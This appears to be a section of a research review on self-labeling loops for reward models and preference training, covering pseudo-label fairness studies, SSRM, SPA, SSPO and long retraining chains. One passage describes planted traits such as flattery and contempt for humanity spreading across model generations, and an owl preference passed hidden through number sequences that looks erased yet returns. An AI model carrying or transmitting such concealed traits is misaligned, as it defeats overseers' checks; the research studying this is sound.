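Pseudo-labels can also reduce differences between groups. In *Mitigating Subgroup Disparities in Multi-Label Speech Emotion Recognition*, Lin, Chou and Lee (2025) trained models to recognize emotions in recordings by actors, deliberately using 20 recordings of one gender for each recording of the other. An existing model predicted each speaker's gender with 94.4% accuracy, and the researchers used these pseudo-labels to give the smaller group more weight or otherwise balance the training.

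Averaged over four ways of doing this, the gender gap in recognizing emotions that were present fell by 29%, from 0.278 to 0.198, while the F1 score fell by about 4%. Using the speakers' true gender reduced the gap by 42%, and sorting the voices into 16 clusters without any gender labels reduced it by 20%. The result doesn't contradict Zhu and colleagues, because the pseudo-labels in this study identified only the speakers' gender and people supplied all the emotion labels. It shows that guessed group membership can help a developer train a model that performs more evenly across groups, even when some guesses are wrong.

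In *Fairness Without Labels*, Dong, Manzano Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) retrained a classifier that guessed gender from photographs of faces, using its own predictions as labels. Before retraining, it was right for 98% of men but only 49% of women on a test set of mostly East Asian faces. The researchers had it label a racially balanced collection of faces and kept the labels with at least 90% confidence for retraining.

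One ordinary round narrowed the gap from 49 to 28 points, even though the first model was very poor at recognizing women in the test set. This is an exception to the idea that the poorly predicted group loses. The new photographs were far more varied than the original training data, and that variety may have mattered more than the errors in their labels.

In a longer series of rounds, ordinary self-labeling left accuracy 43 points higher for men than for women. Dong and colleagues reduced the gap to 5 points by keeping equal numbers of "male" and "female" pseudo-labels each round, which they call pseudo-balancing. Accuracy rose to 77% for women and fell to 82% for men, while overall accuracy rose from 73% to 80%.

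When the pool contained only East Asian women, accuracy for women was 75% with ordinary self-labeling and 44% with pseudo-balancing. Every "male" label in such a pool is wrong, so requiring equal numbers of male and female labels makes half of the pseudo-labels wrong. Results also varied in less extreme cases. With another version of the pool that had equal numbers of men and women, pseudo-balancing left a gap of 35 points. Equal numbers are a sensible target only if the developer has some idea of what the pool contains.

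### How far the comparison with preferences holds

These findings apply most directly to rare judgments on which informed people agree. Like an image classifier, a labeler can overlook a rare subject, confuse it with a common one, or learn from a narrow set of examples. To address this, a developer can keep more of the reliable pseudo-labels on the subject, select varied examples, and check precision against a separate set of human labels.

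Before using a method such as CReST, however, the developer has to define the classes to be counted. The labels A and B can't serve as classes, because the order of the two responses is usually arbitrary. The rare category is the subject of the question, such as burial customs, or a property of the better response, such as following a particular custom. The A and B labels don't identify these categories, so the experiment with 20 broad labels is a closer match than CReST, because it also contained smaller groups that the training labels didn't identify. DCAST's search for varied examples could help with such groups because it doesn't need a list of them.

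The comparison is much weaker for minority judgments. In the earlier example of 1,000 judgments on a cooking question, 300 people wanted a brief answer, but hard labels cut their share from 30% to 1.5% because nothing in the text identified them. CReST would keep every pseudo-label for the brief answer, but there are none to keep. With α at 1/3, it would also discard about a quarter of the labels for the thorough answer, which would raise the minority's share only to 2%.

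DebiasPL would do no better. With λ at 0.5, its correction lowers the probability of the thorough answer from 70% to 60%, so every hard label stays the same. With λ above 1, it would switch every label to the brief answer. Both methods help a model find examples of a class it has overlooked, but the comparisons here all look the same, so no way of sorting them would recover the split.

Zhu and colleagues' theory also treats disagreement in a way that does not suit a study of minority judgments. Their argument that the error bound is tight assumes that each example has one true class. If people split 70 to 30, the version of the bound for human labels includes a 30-point term for answers that differ from the most probable one, so the minority's votes are counted as unavoidable error.

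The benefit ratio has a related problem. A model trained on the 1,000 human judgments always chooses the thorough answer, so its accuracy for the 300 people who want a brief one is zero. A model trained on 20,000 human judgments would also choose the thorough answer every time, so full labeling brings this group no gain. The formula then divides by zero and can't measure the minority's loss.

One could instead compare the loop with a model that knows what each person prefers. For people who want the brief answer, the probability that the model assigns to it starts at 30% and could rise to 100%. After self-labeling it is 1.5%, so the benefit ratio is −0.41. This version does detect the loss, but the developer needs to know which annotators prefer brief answers.

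The data in the fairness experiments included that kind of information or allowed it to be inferred. Zhu and colleagues sorted the Jigsaw comments by the identities they mention, and a voice recording contains strong clues to the speaker's gender. A single anonymous choice between two answers about cooking gives no comparable clue to whether the person choosing prefers brief answers.

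## Experiments that expand a small preference set

Unlike labels for photographs, preference labels have no right answer to check against, so researchers use two substitutes to test whether a small set of judgments expands well. They count how often the final labeler picks the response that a dataset marks as better, or they train a language model on the pseudo-labels and have another AI model judge its answers. Of two influential systems from 2024, one keeps its seed set in the training data every round, and the other uses it only at the start.

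### Semi-supervised reward modeling

He and colleagues call their anchored loop, with its hard labels and 80% threshold, semi-supervised reward modeling (SSRM). Each round starts again from the original model instead of the last round's. They tested three models:

- Gemma-2B, with 2 billion parameters, learned first from 175,000 labeled comparisons. These were a quarter of about 700,000 comparisons from eight public datasets.
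- Llama3-8B, with 8 billion parameters, started with only 43,750 of them, a sixteenth. A quarter of the labels would already have brought it within 2.5 points of its best score.
- PairRM, with 0.4 billion parameters, was already a reward model. It got no seed set and labeled a different dataset of 990,000 comparisons by itself.

The test was RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons in four categories: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. Each comparison has one response marked as better, and the score is how often the model picks that response, as a percentage. Each cell below gives the average score across the four categories, then the Chat Hard score.

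| Stage | PairRM | Gemma-2B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.0 / 53.3 | 48.3 / 50.0 | 52.0 / 53.3 |
| After the seed set | no seed set | 52.4 / 36.0 | 68.8 / 40.8 |
| Round 1 | 68.7 / 43.2 | 55.3 / 37.1 | 79.0 / 52.9 |
| Round 2 | 69.0 / 38.4 | 62.2 / 37.1 | 82.8 / 64.0 |
| Round 3 | 70.1 / 43.0 | 62.5 / 35.7 | 84.2 / 59.2 |
| All original labels | not tested | 65.8 / 37.5 | 86.2 / 65.4 |

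On average, the models' own pseudo-labels gave most of the improvement that the missing labels would have given, with a benefit ratio of 0.76 for Gemma and 0.88 for Llama. Llama's final average was slightly higher than the 83.7 it reached with four times as many original labels and no pseudo-labels.

The confidence threshold kept more than half of the unlabeled comparisons out of each model's final training set. Llama's confidence passed the threshold on only 8% of them in the first round and 47% by the third. Gemma's share rose from 26% to 43%. He and colleagues don't describe which comparisons were excluded. If the models were well calibrated, many would be comparisons on which people disagree, but Zhang and colleagues found that a reward model's confidence barely separates disputed pairs from agreed ones.

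### Simpler answers against longer ones

In these experiments, the Chat Hard column comes closest to testing a competing judgment. According to He and colleagues, the preferred response tends to be longer in the Chat comparisons and simpler in the Chat Hard ones. A model that learns to prefer length therefore does better on Chat and worse on Chat Hard. Similarly, a labeler trained on the cooking questions might learn to favor thorough answers everywhere.

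PairRM lost the most during self-labeling. Its Chat Hard score fell from 53.3 to 43.0, which means it got about 47 more of the category's 456 comparisons wrong. The overall average doesn't show this loss. It rose by 12 points, entirely because the Safety score rose from 39.8 to 88.9. The other three categories together lost slightly.

Gemma's Chat Hard score fell earlier, from 50.0 to 36.0, during training on the original labels. That is well below chance, and three rounds of self-labeling left it there. Training on all the labels raised it only to 37.5, so the self-labeling loop can't be the main cause. He and colleagues suggest that a small model lacks the capacity to learn both tendencies at once. The mix of training data could also be responsible.

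Llama is the exception. The seed set lowered its score to 40.8 as well, so its first pseudo-labels on such comparisons were probably wrong more often than right. If it had treated each kind of comparison separately, training on those labels would have kept it below 50%. Instead it reached 64.0 in the second round before falling to 59.2, so it must have learned something from other comparisons that carried over to these. A labeler can therefore recover from a bad start, at least when the better answer has features that a capable model can learn from other comparisons. Chat Hard still gained the least relative to full labeling, with a benefit ratio of 0.75, compared with 0.88 for Safety, 0.89 for Chat and more than 1 for Reasoning.

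None of these results measure what happened to the preferences of a group of people. RewardBench fixes one correct answer for each comparison, and much of Chat Hard consists of trick questions where the worse response looks attractive. A lower Chat Hard score may therefore mean that the model makes more mistakes, not that it has stopped reflecting somebody's taste. He and colleagues also don't report how often simpler responses won in the seed set, so we can't tell whether the loop preserved or diluted that share. The column does show that self-labeling can raise the average score while sharply lowering the score for one kind of judgment.

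### Spread preference annotation

The second system trains the language model directly and has it write the responses too. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Spread Preference Annotation*, took a dataset of about 60,000 comparisons called UltraFeedback and kept the labels of only 2,000, or 3.3%. They discarded the remaining labels and responses and used only the prompts. Their method, SPA, works as follows:

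1. Train a language model on the 2,000 comparisons with DPO.
2. Have it write two responses to each of 8,000 new prompts.
3. For each response, divide its probability under the current model by its probability under the model from before step 1. The response with the higher ratio wins.
4. Train the model on these pseudo-labels with DPO.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with 20,000 new prompts, and again with 30,000.

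The ratio in step 3, which sets the reward in the DPO formula, compares a response's probability under the current model with its probability before the model saw any preference data. If training doubled the probability of one response and left the other's unchanged, the formula would give the first response a 51.7% chance of being preferred, with β at 0.1 as in the main experiments. SPA would still record the first response as the winner, because SPA uses hard labels and has no confidence threshold.

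SPA allows for uncertainty only in the 10% of comparisons with the least confident labels, where it gives the losing response a tenth of the training weight. The losing responses therefore get about 1% of the total weight. Even if all the disputed comparisons were in that 10%, the labels would be split 90 to 10 where people split 70 to 30.

SPA finds doubtful labels by comparing the current model with the last round's and extending the difference, which imitates a model that has trained further in the same direction. If an earlier round happened to produce some labels that favor a minority's answer, this step could flag them as noise because they go against the trend.

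Kim and colleagues evaluated the results with AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a GPT-4 model compares a system's answers to 805 questions with GPT-4's own. Because such judges tend to rate long answers higher, the benchmark also gives a length-controlled win rate, which estimates the score without the effect of length. Mistral-7B's plain win rate rose from 7.7% after training on the seed set to 21.1% after three rounds, and its length-controlled rate rose from 9.0% to 15.4%. A model trained on all of UltraFeedback's labels without self-labeling had a plain win rate of 10.0% and a length-controlled rate of 11.8%.

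The answers also grew longer, from an average of 901 characters before preference training to 1,802 after the seed set and 2,749 after the second round. When asked what soil suits a cactus, the original model replied in four sentences, while the SPA model gave a numbered list of five ingredients with mixing ratios and shopping advice. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some users might dislike the longer answers. Penalizing length during labeling reduced the average after two rounds only to 2,448 characters, and the win rate dropped by 1.7 points.

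That growth in length is worrying for someone who wants a three-line answer. Length control adjusts the score but doesn't shorten the answers. The growth doesn't prove that SPA diluted a preference for brevity in the seed set, though, because nobody measured how common that preference was among the 2,000 judgments.

### Who made the seed judgments

Kim and colleagues describe their seed set, drawn from UltraFeedback, as human-annotated, but UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, as Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024) note in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*. The "ground-truth" preferences that SPA spread were therefore one AI model's judgments, and another version of the same model judged the outcome. The experiment shows that a few thousand of GPT-4's judgments can make a smaller model's answers more appealing to GPT-4. It can't show what happens to disagreements between people, because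 no people took part.

This also affects other work, because UltraFeedback is one of the eight datasets behind SSRM's results for Gemma and Llama and supplies the seed sets for several later methods.

Kim and colleagues also ran an experiment without a seed set. They started from a version of Mistral-7B that its developer had already trained to follow instructions, and compared its probabilities with those of the pretrained model. The win rate rose from 6.3% to 9.8%, and the length-controlled rate from 10.1% to 11.6%. The preferences that spread in this run came from the developer's instruction training. An improved score after self-labeling therefore does not prove that the seed judgments caused the improvement.

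In the main experiments, though, the seed set seemed to matter. Kim and colleagues took the model from the first round, which had a win rate of 11.9%, and tried different ways of labeling data for the second. Labels that compared its probabilities with those of the model before seed training raised the win rate to 19.6%, while labels based on its probabilities alone raised it only to 12.4%. Almost all of the gain depended on the comparison, which isolates what preference training changed. The no-seed run suggests that the same procedure will amplify any other recent change in a model just as readily.

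Huang and colleagues compared the two kinds of seed set directly. They trained a reward model on a dataset of human judgments from Anthropic, using labels for 15% of it and having the model label the rest. With human labels in the seed set, the model's outputs matched 68.6% of held-out human judgments. When GPT-4o supplied all the seed labels instead, the match fell by one percentage point, to 67.6%. GPT-4o's labels may be close to those most annotators would give. But for a group whose judgments differ from GPT-4o's, the match could have fallen much further without lowering the average by more than one point.

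### Other ways of choosing pseudo-labels

Self-Evolved Reward Learning (Huang and colleagues) gives each response its own score between 0 and 1. It first looks for pairs in which one response scores above 0.55 and the other below 0.45. If there are too few, it takes pairs whose scores differ by at least 0.3, and if those are also too few, it stops. It adds the new pseudo-labels to the training data from earlier rounds, so a wrong early label can stay in use.

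The first filter is much weaker than a threshold of 80%. If the scores are logistic functions of the rewards, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a pair at the cutoff a split of about 60 to 40. A question on which 30% of people disagree with the majority could easily pass and be labeled with the majority's answer. Huang and colleagues also tried stricter cutoffs, but this one gave the most consistent improvement.

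These results are the best evidence here on human judgments, since three of the four datasets came from people. Across twelve combinations of dataset and model, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points and ended close to what full labeling achieved. The first round usually helped most. The second round again selected easy pairs; gains were small, and one model got worse.

*Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (SSPO) can learn from unlabeled responses that aren't paired. It gives each response a reward based on the model's average probability per word. It then finds the cutoff that best separates winners from losers in the seed set, and labels unlabeled responses above it as winners and the rest as losers. SSPO does the labeling and training in a single run, updating the cutoff as training continues. Trained this way on 611 labeled comparisons from UltraFeedback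 and 20,786 unlabeled responses from a chat dataset, Mistral-7B reached a length-controlled win rate of 26.7%, compared with 17.0% for DPO on the 611 comparisons alone.

Nearly all of that improvement is possible without pseudo-labels. A model that learned from the same 611 comparisons and imitated all 20,786 responses, as if every one were good, scored 26.5%. On the plain win rate, imitation accounted for about four fifths of the gain. The seed judgments seem to have contributed little to the selection, and the model mostly picked up the style of the unlabeled responses. In one illustration, SSPO answers a question about sewing on a button with a numbered guide, much like a response in the chat data. The example of a poor answer is a two-sentence reply that some people would prefer.

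The same work retested the two 2024 methods, and their advantage was smaller. With 611 labels and a newer version of Mistral-7B, SPA's length-controlled win rate was 18.2%, only 1.2 points above DPO. SSRM scored 14.9%, below DPO, but it beat DPO by 2.8 points with Llama3-8B.

Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stackelberg Self-Annotation*, kept SPA's seed size and prompts but changed how the model learns from its labels. Their method is named after a game in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The language model is the leader, and the follower is an imaginary opponent that shifts the reward gaps between winning and losing responses to hurt the model most, up to a limit on the average shift. Training against this opponent should make the model less sensitive to wrong pseudo-labels. Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate was 24.4% with the opponent and 19.8% without it.

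This protection is far too weak to restore a minority judgment. Suppose people split 70 to 30, the reward gap is 0.85 to match that split, and every pseudo-label favors the majority. To represent the missing 30%, the opponent would have to move 30% of the gaps from 0.85 to −0.85, an average shift of about 0.5. The limit that worked best was 0.01, and performance had already begun to suffer at 0.1. The opponent also uses only the size of each gap, so it can't distinguish a group's consistent preference from scattered errors.

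In the 2026 work where a weaker model labels Anthropic's comparisons for a stronger one, each pseudo-label is weighted by the weaker model's confidence. Weighting reduces the influence of uncertain labels instead of discarding them as a threshold would, but the less common answer still gets no labels. If the weight rose evenly from 0 at 50% confidence to 1 at 100%, a label with 70% confidence would count for 0.4. In the example with 1,000 cooking judgments and 19,000 pseudo-labels, the minority's share would then fall from 30% to 3.5%, compared with 1.5% under equal weights. Anthropic's public dataset has one label per comparison and no annotator IDs, so nobody can use it to check how individual annotators' preferences fared.

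The table compares the methods in which a model expands its own seed set.

| Method | How it selects or weights labels | Seed set in later training | Breakdown of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSRM | Keeps hard labels with at least 80% confidence | Included in full every round | Type of question |
| SPA | Keeps all hard labels and softens the least certain 10% | Not used again | Type of task |
| Self-Evolved Reward Learning | Keeps pairs with well-separated scores | Stays with earlier training data | Dataset and model |
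| SSPO | Labels single responses by a moving cutoff | Included with falling weight | General, medical and business questions |
| Stackelberg self-annotation | Keeps all labels and trains against a worst case | Part of a growing collection | Model |

None of these breakdowns separates results by annotator or group. Some come close to covering rare judgments, since medical questions are a specialized subject. But SSPO's medical and business tests each used a separate seed set from that field, so they don't show what happens to a few medical comparisons in a large general collection.

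### Sensitivity to the choice of seed set

Theory predicts that random variation in the first sample can persist or even grow in later rounds. To test this on a small scale, Kim and colleagues drew three different seed sets of 2,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback and ran two rounds of SPA on each.

| Measure | Seed set 1 | Seed set 2 | Seed set 3 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled win rate, DPO alone | 9.03 | 8.74 | 9.54 | 0.16 |
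| Length-controlled win rate, SPA | 16.23 | 13.77 | 16.38 | 2.10 |
| Plain win rate, DPO alone | 7.68 | 7.17 | 7.59 | 0.07 |
| Plain win rate, SPA | 19.94 | 20.06 | 19.74 | 0.03 |

The variance on the length-controlled measure was 13 times larger after self-labeling, but the three plain win rates were, if anything, closer together than before.

With only three draws, a variance ratio of 13 or more would turn up by chance about 7% of the time if the true variances were equal and the scores roughly normal. The benchmark also adds sampling error, up to 1.3 points for a win rate near 15% on 805 questions, though some of it cancels when models are compared because they all answer the same questions.

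The second seed set gave the lowest length-controlled win rate and the highest plain win rate. It may have happened to favor longer answers, and the loop may then have strengthened that tendency. Kim and colleagues don't report answer lengths for each seed set, so this is a guess. It suggests looking for path dependence in the kinds of answers models give as well as in their win rates, since two models can win equally often with quite different kinds of answer.

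The test also varied only which questions the seed set contained, because all three seed sets were random samples of the same judge's opinions. Seed sets from different groups of people could differ much more.

The size of the seed set had a clearer effect. Kim and colleagues tried four sizes, from 0.8% of UltraFeedback (about 500 comparisons) to 10% (about 6,000). The model trained on the largest seed set beat the one trained on the smallest by 3.8 points on the plain win rate with DPO alone, and by 12.5 points after two rounds of SPA. Self-labeling therefore increased the advantage of starting with more original judgments.

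Chu and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by reversing a random quarter of the 2,000 seed judgments. For Mistral-7B, the length-controlled win rate fell from 26.9% to 19.7% and the plain rate from 31.9% to 18.5%. For Llama3-8B, the length-controlled rate rose from 33.3% to 43.7% and the plain rate from 40.1% to 46.7%. Chu and colleagues suggest that the reversed labels kept Llama from overfitting the small seed set. Variation between runs may also play a part, since both of Mistral's scores without reversed labels differ by 2 to 4 points between this test and the main results.

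Whatever the reason, Llama's benchmark score improved after 500 seed judgments were reversed, so the benchmark seems to be a poor gauge of whether those judgments survive.

Random reversals also differ from a minority's judgments. Reversing a quarter of the labels at random turns a 70 to 30 split into 60 to 40. This halves the majority's lead on every subject but rarely changes which side is ahead, so a labeler can still learn the majority's answer. A more revealing test would reverse only the judgments on one subject, or only those from one group, and check the final labeler's answers on those questions.

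One experiment with SSPO used labels that contained almost no usable information. It trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to prefer the shortest of ten words over the longest. With ten labeled pairs, half of them reversed, SSPO chose correctly 75.7% of the time, compared with 57.1% for DPO. With 100 labeled pairs, also half reversed, SSPO's accuracy was only 56.3%. Labels that are wrong half the time favor neither answer, so the 75.7% accuracy must have come from something else, such as the model's existing tendencies, the choice of training settings or luck. SSPO's developers nevertheless treat it as evidence of robustness. A real loop that does well with very few seed judgments might do so for similar reasons.

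### Keeping or dropping the seed set

The methods also differ in how much influence the seed labels keep after the first round. In SSRM's last round, seed labels still made up 43% of Gemma's training data but only 12% of Llama's. If the confident pseudo-labels on a disputed question all favored the majority, a minority with 30% of the seed labels would have 13% of all labels in Gemma's case and 4% in Llama's. SPA, by contrast, trains only on pseudo-labels from its first round on, so the minority's preferences can persist only in the model's parameters. SPA also uses each round's model as the reference for the next, so the DPO penalty limits the change within each round but not the total drift.

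In a rough comparison of the SSRM results, the Chat Hard score fell by 10 points for PairRM, which had no seed set to return to, and stayed level or rose for Gemma and Llama, which had one. However, PairRM is also the smallest model and used different data, so the missing seed set may not explain the drop. Llama improved far more than Gemma despite having a smaller share of original labels, so size or general ability probably mattered more here than anchoring to those labels.

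SSPO offers a more controlled test, which keeps the seed set throughout and varies its weight. With 6,113 labeled comparisons, giving the seed set a fixed weight of 10% instead of 50% reduced the length-controlled win rate from 29.3% to 27.5% for Mistral-7B and from 19.6% to 18.5% for Llama3-8B. A third, smaller model hardly changed. More weight on the original judgments thus helped a little on average, though the standard schedule, in which the weight falls during training, did slightly better than either fixed weight. The difference could be much larger for a minority, because with hard labels its share depends directly on the seed set's weight.

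A clean test would run the same model on the same seed set and pool twice, once with anchoring and once without, and follow a known disagreement through each round. The long retraining chains in the next section come closer to this test, but for text rather than preference labels.

### What average scores leave out

Huang and colleagues trained one reward model on all the human labels in Anthropic's data and another on a small seed set plus pseudo-labels. The first agreed with 70.5% of held-out human judgments and the second with 68.6%. Even with such similar agreement rates, the two models could differ on as few as 2% of the comparisons or as many as 61%, depending on how often they go against the same judgments.

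Even the fully trained model disagreed with about three in ten judgments, and because the labels are anonymous, we can't tell which of those were mistakes and which were settled minority views. As in the cooking example, accuracy also wouldn't reflect a drop in the probability the model gives the minority's answer.

Win rates are also limited because they measure the judge's preferences. With GPT-4 as the judge, they don't show whether people whose preferences differ from GPT-4's still get what they want. Length control removes one known bias of such judges, but no similar correction exists for a preference for caution, a certain tone or a particular religious custom.

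Researchers could learn more from existing data. He et al. hid the original labels of more than half a million comparisons before Gemma and Llama labeled them. Comparing the hidden labels with the pseudo-labels for each round and dataset would show which kinds of judgment the threshold discarded and which the labeler reversed. That might be enough to study rare judgments, but studying minority judgments would still require new labels from several identified annotators per comparison.

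## Experiments that retrain language models on their own output for many rounds

Three rounds of self-labeling may be too few to show a loop's long-term effect. Researchers have run longer chains, some of 20 rounds, using generated text instead of preference labels. Most of these experiments give the first model a known tendency and check whether it grows, fades or stays the same in later models. Fading is good if the tendency is harmful, but if the tendency stands for a minority's preference, fading means that preference is being diluted.

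### Planted traits under supervised training

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, followed seven traits: superstitious optimism, a mystical tone, hopelessness, flattery, contempt for humanity, reckless advice, and pessimism about the stock of the chipmaker NVIDIA. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) The supervised version of the experiment works like this:

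1. Train a chat model to imitate a small set of AI-written answers that show the trait. The result is the seed model.
2. Have the seed model answer open-ended questions about work, health and everyday decisions.
3. Train a fresh copy of the original model to imitate those answers.
4. Have the new model answer questions in turn, and go back to step 3.

Because every round starts from the original model, the trait can pass from one model to the next only through the text. For each trait, GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers to 12 questions on a scale from 1 to 100. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points above the seed model's.

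Most traits faded or stayed level. Superstitious optimism grew when the seed set had 24 examples and each round used 30 or 40 answers, but with 26 seed examples it fell to almost nothing by the sixth round. Larger samples made traits last longer without making them stronger. The mystical tone stayed roughly constant with 250 or 1,000 answers per round, and with enough seed examples it lasted at least 20 rounds. This fits the theory that the influence of the first data fades more slowly when each round passes on more data. In a second setting, where the models wrote and imitated free-standing documents, traits grew in only 12 of 270 runs, and this growth usually ruined the writing. One very optimistic model ended up producing mostly emojis.

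Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, tested whether a preference survives when the training text never mentions it. They trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model to prefer owls, had them continue sequences of numbers, and discarded any output that contained words. They then trained fresh copies of the original model on the numbers alone and repeated the process for ten rounds. When asked to choose an animal, the three owl-preferring models always mentioned owls. The rate fell to 55.6% after the first round and 21.1% after the tenth, while the original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. The preference therefore survived all ten rounds, though each round after the first removed about a tenth of what was left. The exact rates may not be typical, because Vo and colleagues chose two of the three owl-preferring models based on how many of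 their outputs passed the filter.

When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's question, the final models stopped mentioning owls altogether. Yet the models' internal activity still differed from the original model's in the direction associated with owls. Adding that difference to the original model's activity made the original model mention owls even without the system prompt. A preference can therefore look erased in one test and reappear under other instructions, so researchers should use more than one test to check whether a labeler has lost a judgment.

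### Preference training with and without restarts

Results changed when Roe and colleagues replaced imitation with DPO. They wanted to simulate a company that keeps updating a model for users who always prefer its newest answers, so every comparison ranked a response from the latest model above one from the original model. The experiment began with 100 seed comparisons, and each later round used 40 to 160 new ones.

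In the continual version, each round continued training the previous round's model. Superstitious optimism and the mystical tone grew strongly, in some runs almost to the maximum. Contempt for humanity grew moderately, and reckless advice barely grew. In most of these runs the AI judge still rated the answers as coherent, although the sentences became much shorter. When each round restarted from the original model, the traits mostly stopped growing. The one exception used larger batches and a learning rate that didn't decline, and its scores stopped rising after the second round.

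Roe and colleagues also trained a single model repeatedly to imitate its own documents, and no trait grew noticeably, so continual training wasn't enough by itself to amplify traits. Imitation trains the model to match the previous model's level of a trait, and it tends to fall a little short. Preference training pushes the model past that level, away from the original model's answers. If one short round doubled the odds of an optimistic answer, five continual rounds would multiply the odds by 32, while a model that restarted each round would only ever double them. The DPO penalty doesn't prevent this compounding because, as in SPA, the reference model changes along with the training.

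However, restarting may protect a model only if each round is short. Comparisons built this way imply a reward equal to the logarithm of the latest model's probability for a response divided by the original's. By the formula behind DPO, a restarted model that fits its comparisons perfectly would raise that ratio to the power 1/β. With β at 0.4, the highest value Roe and colleagues tried, odds that had doubled would grow to 5.7 times the original after one more round and 76 times after two. Their models saw each comparison only once, so they probably stopped far short of a perfect fit. A company that restarts but trains on millions of comparisons can't assume the same result.

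Restarting also limits path dependence. An early mistake can carry over to later models if the next labeler repeats it in the new data or if it stays in the parameters, and restarting prevents the second. Of the two preference loops from 2024, SSRM restarts every round and SPA doesn't. SPA also gets its labels by comparing the current model with an earlier one, so it resembles the setup in which traits grew.

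### How much depends on the first model

Roe and colleagues also reran supervised settings in which a trait had grown. In 170 reruns they kept the seed model and changed only the random numbers used in later rounds, and the trait grew again in 43 of them, or 25%. In another 170 they retrained the seed model too, and the trait grew in one. Hopelessness grew in 20 of 30 reruns with the original seed model and in none of 30 with a new one.

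The reason seems to be that a model can pick up a trait suddenly. Going from 14 to 16 seed examples raised hopelessness in the seed model from about 5% to 40%, and two more examples took it past 80%. Near such a threshold, a retrained seed model often failed to learn the trait, which left nothing to amplify. Similarly, whether the first labeler learns a rare judgment from a handful of seed examples might depend on luck in training.

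The difference between 25% and 1% is strong evidence that the first model matters. But the rates are low overall partly because Roe and colleagues reran only settings that had already produced an unusual result, and unusual results tend not to recur.

### Gender gaps in generated biographies

A model may also strengthen a tendency that nobody deliberately introduced. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained a small model (0.5 billion parameters) on 27,752 human-written biographies of people in 28 professions. Then, in each of five rounds, the model wrote new biographies and trained on them. In the "seeded" version, it continued a real biography from its first 30 tokens (words or parts of words), so people had written nearly half of the text. In the "few-shot" version, it wrote whole biographies after seeing three real ones as examples.

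To test for bias, Proskurina and colleagues gave each model real biographies and asked it to choose between the person's profession and a similar one, such as nurse and physician. They then compared its accuracy for men and women in each profession. The overall gap is the square root of the average of these differences squared, so professions with large differences count for more. The table gives this gap in percentage points, along with the final score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Before the first round, the gap was 13.2 and the MMLU score was 42.1.

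| Training text and starting model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Final MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text only, continual | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | not run | 34.6 |
| Seeded, restarted | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 | 39.1 |
| Seeded, continual | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 | 32.1 |
| Few-shot, restarted | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 | 37.3 |
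| Few-shot, continual | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 | 24.6 |

The gap widened in the first round of all four versions that used the model's own text, while MMLU scores fell by less than two points. This supports Proskurina and colleagues' main claim that bias can grow before ordinary measures of quality show a problem. Repeated training on human biographies also lowered the MMLU score by almost eight points, but it left the gap slightly smaller. So the narrow subject matter probably caused much of the loss of knowledge, and the model's own text probably caused the wider gap.

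Proskurina and colleagues also point out that perplexity improved from 16.1 to 10.6 in the seeded continual version. This is weak evidence of quality, because they measured perplexity on each round's training text, and text written by a model is easy for a similar model to predict.

A narrower gap isn't always an improvement. In the few-shot continual version, the gap returned almost to its starting size, but by then the model's MMLU score had fallen to the level of random guessing and the model had become worse at recognizing professions.

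Male nurses are the closest example of a small group within a larger category, since about 91% of the nurses in the test data are women. At the start, the model recognized male nurses 9 points less often than female ones. Over five seeded continual rounds, this gap was 7, 8, 16, 25 and then 43 points. With restarts, it fluctuated and ended at 12. Restarting didn't help with professors, where the gap in favor of men ended at 49 points with restarts and 31 without. Proskurina and colleagues report one figure per round with no margin of error, and the gap for some professions changes by more than 40 points between rounds, so the averages are more trustworthy than the results for any single profession.

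### Rare sentence patterns

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* tests predictions from iterated learning, the theory that a chain of learners drifts toward its prior. Two models with 7 billion parameters each wrote 50,000 passages per round for ten rounds, and every round restarted from the original model. The experiment tracked 50 kinds of sentence construction, sorted by how common they were. The rarest quarter kept 32% of its original variety, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, disappeared after about four rounds on average, while basic sentence patterns lasted almost nine. By the third round, rare irregular verbs were also becoming regular, with "wringed" replacing "wrung", but "went" survived in most cases.

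Part of this loss comes from how the models sampled their text. They wrote at a temperature of 0.8, which raises the odds of one word over another to the power 1/0.8, or 1.25. If a model gives two forms of a verb probabilities of 70% and 30%, it writes the less common form only 26% of the time. If each new model learned those frequencies exactly, the share would fall to 16% after three rounds and below 0.1% after ten. Sampling at a temperature below 1 therefore acts like partly hardening the labels. In the experiment, sentence variety after ten rounds was 2.6 bits at a temperature of 0.5, 3.1 at 0.8 and 3.5 at 1.0. The models also never used words in the bottom 5% of probability at each step, which makes rare forms rarer even at a temperature of 1.

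The starting text had little effect on the final result. One chain began with ordinary writing and another with artificial passages whose grammar was perfectly regular. On a measure of how consistently similar sentence structures express similar meanings, their scores started at 0.41 and 0.52, rose slightly until the third round, and ended at 0.31 and 0.33. This is what the theory predicts for a chain without anchoring. A good seed set would not protect a rare judgment in such a chain, because the seed set would lose its influence whether it was good or bad.

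Filtering helped only when it selected for quality. Discarding a random 30% of the passages each round changed almost nothing, while keeping the best 70% held the consistency score at 0.48 and variety at 4.3 bits. A larger model rated the passages on whether they were coherent and whether someone could answer questions about them and summarize them accurately. Those criteria favor specific, informative text. A confidence threshold on preference labels favors labels that agree with what the labeling model has already learned, so there's no reason to expect it to preserve variety in the same way.

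### Models that reward themselves

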